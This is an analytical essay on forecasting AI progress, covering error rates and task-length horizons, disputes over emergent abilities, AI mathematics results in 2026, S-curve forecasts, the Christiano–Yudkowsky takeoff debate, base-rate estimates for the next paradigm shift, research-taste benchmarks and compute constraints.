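When a model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing a 50-step task without error rises from under 1% to about 60%, assuming errors are independent. Someone who tested only the whole task would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

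The last column shows why time horizons can grow exponentially. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, the task length a model completes half the time is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) steps, or about 0.69/ε when ε is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, whether the error falls from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the error rate shrinks by a constant proportion each year, as ImageNet's roughly did, the length doubles at regular intervals. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in single-step accuracy can hide large gains in the length of tasks a model can complete.

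In practice, a model's mistakes aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same risk, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. Some tasks apparently contain a step that a given model can't do at all, so being more reliable on the other steps won't help it complete them.

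Models can also detect and correct their own mistakes. A model that errs on 10% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors is effectively 99% reliable per step, which raises its success rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to about 60%. Reasoning models learned to check their own work, so a modest new skill may have had a large effect on long tasks.

Cotra describes another possible threshold, at which AI agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks. People can hardly divide a one-hour task among several workers, but they routinely divide a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks. Teams of such agents might therefore manage projects of any length, and time horizons would stop being a useful limit. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

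The same progress raises scores more abruptly on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI notes that on a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with 140 index points would score 12%, and one with 160 would score 88%. With a slope of 0.05, the scores would be 38% and 62%. At 14 index points a year, this 20-point gain would take 17 months in either case, but progress would look much more abrupt on the steep benchmark.

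### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below about 13 billion weights and much higher from that size up.

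Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two measures that give no credit for nearly correct answers. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size.

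They also deliberately produced an emergent ability in convolutional networks. Networks of LeNet's type become steadily better at reading single MNIST digits as they grow. But as in the 50-step example, the ability seems to appear suddenly if a network gets credit only for reading a whole group of digits without a mistake.

The jumps matter even though Schaeffer and colleagues explained where many of them come from. A bank can't use a cheque reader that gets only most of the digits in an amount right, so the all-or-nothing score is the correct one for the bank. Their result helps forecasters mainly by suggesting what to measure. Someone who had tracked accuracy on single digits could have predicted roughly when whole amounts would become readable.

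Such predictions are harder in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as validating on different text, could change the pattern completely. By 2025, researchers could explain many sudden jumps after the fact, but they often couldn't predict when a task would become possible.

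In late 2026 the opposite mismatch appeared. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from its earlier trend, but the Epoch index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Whatever the cause, a break in the quantity developers train for may not show up in what models can do, just as a smooth improvement in that quantity can suddenly make a task possible.

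### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest recent case of a new capability. A few years ago language models could not reliably multiply, and in mid-2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

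A count of newly solved problems can include old solutions. On a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and nobody had updated the list. In August 2026, METR (2026) judged that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but was hard to benchmark. The most-discussed problems are a better test because hardly anyone would overlook a proof of one.

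The largest batch of results came from OpenAI in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, completely solving 63% of the 372 and solving special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a program might find by searching through many cases. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

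The 372 results amount to a success rate of 9%, which shows how a steady gain can lead to many discoveries at once. Six months of progress is about seven points on the Epoch index. On a test with a slope of 0.2, seven points would raise a 2% success rate to just under 8%. A mathematician who tried the model on one problem would probably see it fail both before and after those six months. On 4,000 problems, the number of successes would rise from 80 to about 300. The slope is only an illustration, but progress would look abrupt in any case when models can easily be tried on thousands of problems.

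The 2026 results are "transformative" in the first sense, a jump above trend. Thirty-two problems were solved in half a year. At the average rate since 1992, that would have taken more than 34 years, so the discontinuity is over 33 years. By AI Impacts' standard this is substantial but not large, and it is several times AlexNet's three to six years. The finding depends on measuring progress by the number of problems solved, since the Epoch index shows no comparable jump in the same months.

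They are an even clearer case of a task becoming possible for the first time. No earlier computer system could settle famous open questions across many fields, including some that people had tried and failed to settle for generations.

They don't yet qualify in the third sense, which requires a large effect on the economy and society. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expected some of the ideas to prove useful once people understood them, which is how mathematics has usually affected the rest of the world. That could take decades, or much less time if AI also finds the applications.

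### A forecast that progress would level off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the exponential growth in time horizons might already be ending. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models from METR's data. Such a curve starts out like an exponential, then levels off after an inflection point where growth begins to slow. They put that point at 6 June 2025.

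The ceiling of an S-curve of this kind is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point, with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours when METR added it to its page on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the paper's ceiling. METR had published a figure of about five hours for Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released a month earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the forecast first among S-curves that people predicted too soon. Its other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise and official forecasts that solar power's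 growth was about to slow.

Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge why their fit was fragile. They fitted their simple curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm. Missing GPT-5's time horizon by 10% is an error of 14 minutes, while predicting double GPT-4's is an error of 4 minutes. Once squared, the GPT-5 error counts about 12 times as much. A few recent models therefore determined most of the curve's shape, and a gently bending curve will almost always fit a few points.

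S-curves are also hard to recognise before they flatten. If growth follows an S-curve with ceiling γ, a model with time horizon h falls short of the exponential by a fraction h/γ. With a ceiling of 100 hours, a 10-hour model would be only 10% below the exponential. A 50-hour model, at the inflection point, would be 50% below, or one doubling behind. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so either shortfall could easily fall within it. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting S-curves, noting that small differences in the early data lead to wildly different ceilings.

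The failure refutes one particular curve and is a good reason to distrust anyone who dates the end of a trend from a slight bend in the latest points. It doesn't show that the exponential is right. Opus 4.6 was above the exponential trend too, and it led people to overestimate future progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, although it comes from new tasks.

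Ge and colleagues also had a second model, which Opus 4.6 hardly tested. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. The basic curve passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, shows no flattening, but it covers only a few months after the two forecasts diverge and relies on a new set of tasks.

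Their argument for the second model doesn't depend on the exact dates. If several technologies multiply each other's effects and each follows its own S-curve, the product can look exponential as long as a new one takes off whenever an old one flattens. The airspeed record rose this way through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, until it stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Ge and colleagues therefore think that continued exponential progress in AI requires further breakthroughs as large as reasoning, and they leave others to judge whether these will come.

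## Will the next decade need another breakthrough, and how soon might one come?

Mathematics, programming and much of AI research probably don't need another breakthrough, because AI already does expert work in all three. Physical work may need one, and so may progress in general once computing budgets stop growing so fast. A simple rule based on the time since the last advance gives a 53% chance that another advance as large as the transformer will arrive within ten years. Reasonable changes to the rule's assumptions give estimates from 37% to about 85%.

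### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks read cheques in the 1990s, considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to build an alternative (*A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina, 2026). His startup, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict how the physical world will change in response to an action. A robot with a good world model could compare several plans before moving and choose the one that reaches its goal. LeCun's main evidence, as reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), is that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training.

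Robots may lag behind language models because they lack training data, not because they need a new principle. LeCun's networks did badly on photographs in 2008, largely because they had too few examples. Language models learned from a vast stock of existing text, but no comparable record exists of physical tasks such as folding laundry. More data and better training might solve the problem, as they did for photographs. LeCun may still be right that a new principle is needed, as he was right about learned features in 2008. But his supporters then had no way of knowing whether they would wait four years or forty, and the timing is just as hard to predict now.

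박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun also thinks AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system can't appear suddenly. This fits his prediction of a breakthrough only if world models mature slowly. Convolutional networks matured slowly, but they had to wait for faster chips.

Gary Marcus still expects general intelligence to need more than deep learning, but he and the large laboratories disagree partly about what counts as going beyond it. A language model that writes a proof and sends it to a conventional program for checking is already a hybrid of deep learning and conventional software, though not the kind he had in mind.

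An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* concedes much of the critics' case: models still need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and after training they are frozen and learn only superficially. The researcher once expected language models to mature into a limited, safe technology while a new approach took over, as had happened before in AI, but no longer thinks these weaknesses limit the danger much, because an inefficient learner can still become very capable. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since a proof is just as useful to a laboratory however much data the model needed to learn to produce it.

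### A normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that another breakthrough would change daily life quickly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing a method from making products with it and reorganising work around those products, and they expect the reorganisation to take decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices, which took a generation or more.

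So far, radiology and some of the financial evidence support them. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) discusses why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing in a year when METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

Their argument is weaker for AI research. Hospitals have to satisfy insurers and regulators before they can rely on a new program, but an AI company can use its own model right away to help develop the next one. If that makes research much faster, methods could change several times while the rest of the economy is still adopting the first.

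### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the shape of progress

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, has long been the best-known defender of continuous progress in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his argument that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, which would also have been valuable. When many people are looking for profitable improvements, they are unlikely to miss a large one.

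He turned this into a testable forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year, and doubling in four years would require about 19% a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI since the 2000s, accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that they have proportionate effects. In 2021, he and Christiano argued over cases such as the Wright brothers, whose earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Yudkowsky also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

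Yudkowsky's best example is the nuclear reactor. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium releases k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, one neutron has become k¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If k is 0.999, that is about 0.00005, so the reaction has died out. If k is 1.001, it is about 22,000. A builder who adds uranium steadily sees almost no activity and then a sudden surge. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI will behave like this, with perhaps a month between systems that are mediocre at it and systems that are great.

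The two also disagreed about what the gap between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Yudkowsky's example was that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have not built even limited spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, and he expected them to pick up such gains along the way. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that small design changes can unlock many abilities at once, regardless of the designer's goal.

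Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-inspired AI, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* that a fairly simple and very general learning method must exist, because people learned to farm, write and do physics with essentially one kind of brain. He doubts that language models use this method. He expects that once someone finds it, little further research will be needed to get from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence.

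AlexNet's history partly supports both Byrnes and Christiano. Similar networks had seemed weak on photographs four years earlier, as Byrnes would expect of a neglected method. But AlexNet's record was only three to six years ahead of the trend, and few people had been training large networks on ImageNet. Christiano similarly explains AlphaGo's jump by saying that too few people cared about computer Go to make the smaller advances before it. After 2012, many more teams entered the ImageNet contest, and progress was fast but came in several large steps instead of one. That supports Christiano's view, provided the next important idea comes from a crowded part of the field. An unfunded idea could still produce results well above the trend.

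Events since the debate are also evidence against Yudkowsky's figure of a month for the stage in which AI is partly helpful to researchers. Programs that help researchers write code already existed in 2021, and AI has become steadily more useful in research since then, so this stage has lasted at least five years.

Gradual progress can still be fast. In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI could take over all of AI research in anywhere from several months to several years, and that algorithms might improve more in the six months after that takeover than they have since the transformer. In November he told Patel that if developers don't slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

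This is hard to reconcile with his forecast about world output, which is not currently on a path to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the economy would first have to grow at around 19% a year for several years for his forecast to hold, even though the technology could do far more. Delays in adoption might cause that, but then the smooth curve would come from slow institutions, not AI itself. Yudkowsky predicted something similar, with growth staying ordinary until a system no longer needs anyone's permission.

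### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky found few questions on which their predictions for the years before superintelligence differed. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%. He wrote that a gold medal would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

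OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. OpenAI used a general reasoning model with no tools or internet access, and it had the same time as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours each.

Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did. If his figure is treated as exactly 16%, someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky's view. That is a modest shift from a single bet, and it is unclear which part of his view made his forecast better. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that a Google model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad two months earlier, and that the AI systems failed on the one "brutal" problem in the 2025 contest. Progress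 seems to have been faster than Christiano expected, but not much less smooth.

### Forecasting from the time already waited

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He grants that it needs one and asks how long a new paradigm usually takes. The landmarks he lists are neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024.

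He then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. Astral Codex Ten has elsewhere explained it with geysers. A geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago is likely to erupt again within the hour, but if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, you would need astonishing luck to have arrived just in time for the next eruption.

The formula takes three steps. Let T be the full interval between two advances, and t the part that has already passed. If you arrive at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within s years if T is at most t + s, which is the same as t/T being at least t/(t + s). The probability of that is

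1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

The chance is a quarter when s is a third of t, and one half when s equals t. Alexander says that a trend should continue "on average" for as long as it has lasted, but he must mean the median, because very long waits are common enough under this formula to make the average infinite.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | Chance within ten years |
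|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, dated to 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 38% |
| Deep learning, dated to AlexNet in 2012 | 14 | 4.7 years | 42% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 53% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 83% |

Alexander uses the 2010 and 2017 rows. These chances are far above the 1% to 5% estimated from base rates for a decade, but that estimate was for jumps worth about a century of earlier progress.

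His conclusion holds even for people who are quite sceptical. Those who think AI needs another breakthrough as big as deep learning should still give it a 25% chance of arriving by about 2031. That chance is too high to ignore for anyone who needs ten years to prepare.

### How well would the rule have worked before?

On Alexander's list, the next advance after the multilayer perceptron (1967) came in 2010. In 1977, after a ten-year wait, the rule would have given a 50% chance of an advance within the next ten years, but it took another 33. In 2005, after a 38-year wait, the rule would have given a 21% chance, and the advance came five years later.

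For starting years from 1968 to 2009, the rule gives an average probability of 38% that the next advance will come within ten years. It came within ten years for 10 of those 42 starting years, or 24%. The rule's forecasts were therefore too high, though one long interval is weak evidence of how well it works in general. Its errors were also predictable, because it gave the highest probabilities in the years just after an advance. If interest in AI peaks soon after breakthroughs, people tend not to ask about the next one at a random time, and it is probably further off than the rule implies.

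The choice of breakthroughs on the list matters at least as much. The list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, although back-propagation became popular in the mid-1980s and made most later work possible. Adding it at 1986 raises the 2005 forecast from 21% to 34%. Convolutional networks are listed only as part of deep learning. Reasoning models are on the list, but Alexander doesn't treat them as equal to the transformer. Ge and colleagues, who forecast that AI progress would level off, treated reasoning as a technology on the scale of the basic language model. If reasoning counts as a comparable advance, the last one arrived two years ago, and the chance of another within ten years is 83%.

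The formula also ignores all the earlier waits. It gives the same answer as a model in which advances arrive at random at some constant rate, every rate seems equally plausible beforehand, and the years since the last advance are the only evidence. Someone who keeps that model but uses the record from 1967 to 2026 has two transformer-sized advances in 59 years. The chance of at least one more in ten years is then

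1 − (59/69)³ ≈ 37%

and for an advance as large as deep learning, of which there was only one, it is 1 − (59/69)², or 27%.

The field has grown enormously, so a constant rate probably understates the chance of another advance. Suppose the chance depends on how much research has been done since the last advance, rather than how many years have passed, and that the amount done each year doubles every four years. The next ten years would then contain almost six times as much research as the nine since the transformer, and the same rule would give about an 85% chance in that time. The chance would reach 25% in only 16 months.

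Alexander considers this kind of adjustment but leaves it out. He notes that fields usually attract more researchers over time, but the easy discoveries go first, and the two effects roughly cancel. He suspects that AI will progress faster than this pattern implies, because its research workforce has grown unusually fast and AI itself will soon contribute to the research. The range of 37% to 85% seems to be a fair reflection of how much we can infer from the historical record alone. I would not use it to rule out a new paradigm this decade or to count on one.

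### What has changed since 2012

A new method would not have to wait more than twenty years for faster computers, as convolutional networks did. Alexander observes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Large computing clusters now exist, so someone who invented an equally good method today could test it at full scale within months if a company were willing to pay.

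Laboratories' willingness to try alternatives is less certain. Alexander expects them to avoid risky ones for as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he predicts a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress continues from where it left off. AlexNet supports the idea that an existing proposal can be enough, since its main ideas had been available since 1989. But most vision researchers kept working on hand-designed features until someone else won the contest with AlexNet, rather than trying every old proposal in a few months as Alexander's prediction would suggest.

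Choosing between proposals is also harder than Alexander's account suggests. Some methods become useful only with more compute, but most that look unimpressive at small scale stay that way, so a laboratory would need many expensive tests to find the exceptions. Cheaper experiments and better judgement about which ones to run would help.

### AI systems that design experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured that judgement directly. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI under test described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent ran it on one Nvidia H100 and reported the result. The coding agent was the same in every run, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the best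 human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

The score is a ratio of compute. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, which means the experts needed less than three hours to match what it achieved in 40.

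Scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, while the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Scores can accelerate when quality does not because another ten hours of chip time adds very little late in an attempt, so a slightly better result corresponds to many more hours.

The three-month doubling can't continue for long on these tasks, because even a researcher with excellent judgement can't finish an experiment before the network has trained. Another year of doubling would raise the score to about 37, and a model would then need barely an hour to match what an expert does in 40 hours.

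To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by how far they departed from published work. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human experts didn't invent a component either, so this isn't decisive evidence of a limit on the AI systems. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts, and 8% modified a part. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything. AlexNet would probably have counted as a combination of known parts with a few modifications.

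Other results give more reason for caution. The tasks had a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. In the attempts they reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, while the best human researchers measured the effect of chance at the start.

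TasteVal also gives every researcher a problem to solve, whereas a new paradigm usually begins with someone choosing an unpopular one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that choice by asking models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the model's result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. But agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of the taste that leads to breakthroughs, since a model that agreed perfectly with vision researchers in 2008 would have rejected LeCun's work.

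Cost may matter more than either score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, so a laboratory could pay for about 32 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. If gwern is right that neural networks were neglected until researchers could afford many failures, AI systems that do research could help other neglected ideas in the same way, at least those that show their value on a single chip.

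### Would faster research sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold for self-sustaining AI progress, similar to the one in Yudkowsky's neutron analogy. The threshold is how much each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must add to research effort. They put it at 0.154, or roughly 15% more effort per point, and estimate the actual effect at about 0.09, which is too small for progress to sustain itself.

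Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments. Since December 2025, scores on their tasks have doubled with every 4.6 index points, a rate of ln 2/4.6, or about 0.151 per point. If AI ran all the research, progress would then sustain itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers, which is uncertain. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

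Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figure into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone causes runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both calculations assume that skill on small, tidy tasks grows at the same rate as skill in large projects, which nobody has shown. They call the calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

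Expert estimates of when full automation will arrive still vary widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability at slightly less than 30% by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months, though his own range is wider.

### Chips, power and harder ideas

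Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an analysis listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Ten years at that rate would multiply it by about 145,000. If chips halved the energy they use per operation every two years, a 32-fold saving over the decade, electricity use would still have to grow about 4,500-fold. Even if AI now used only a thousandth of the world's electricity, it would then need four and a half times today's entire supply.

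So the growth in compute will slow well before 2036, whatever happens to demand. Data may run short too, though Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate it and that nobody knows how long they can keep doing so. Progress would then depend more on better methods, and another breakthrough would be most needed just when the cost of experiments began to fall more slowly.

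Ideas also tend to become harder to find. In many sciences, the number of researchers has had to grow exponentially to keep discoveries coming at a constant rate. AI could supply the extra researchers, but each would need chips both to think and to run experiments. Extra thinking can replace some of the experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, its estimated efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. Its total costs also rose by 53%.

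A shortage of chips would slow the search for a new paradigm but not stop it. Even if computing capacity stopped growing, it would still be far greater than what the people who developed AlexNet or the transformer had. The harder task would be deciding which unproven methods deserve a large share of that capacity while language models are still earning money.
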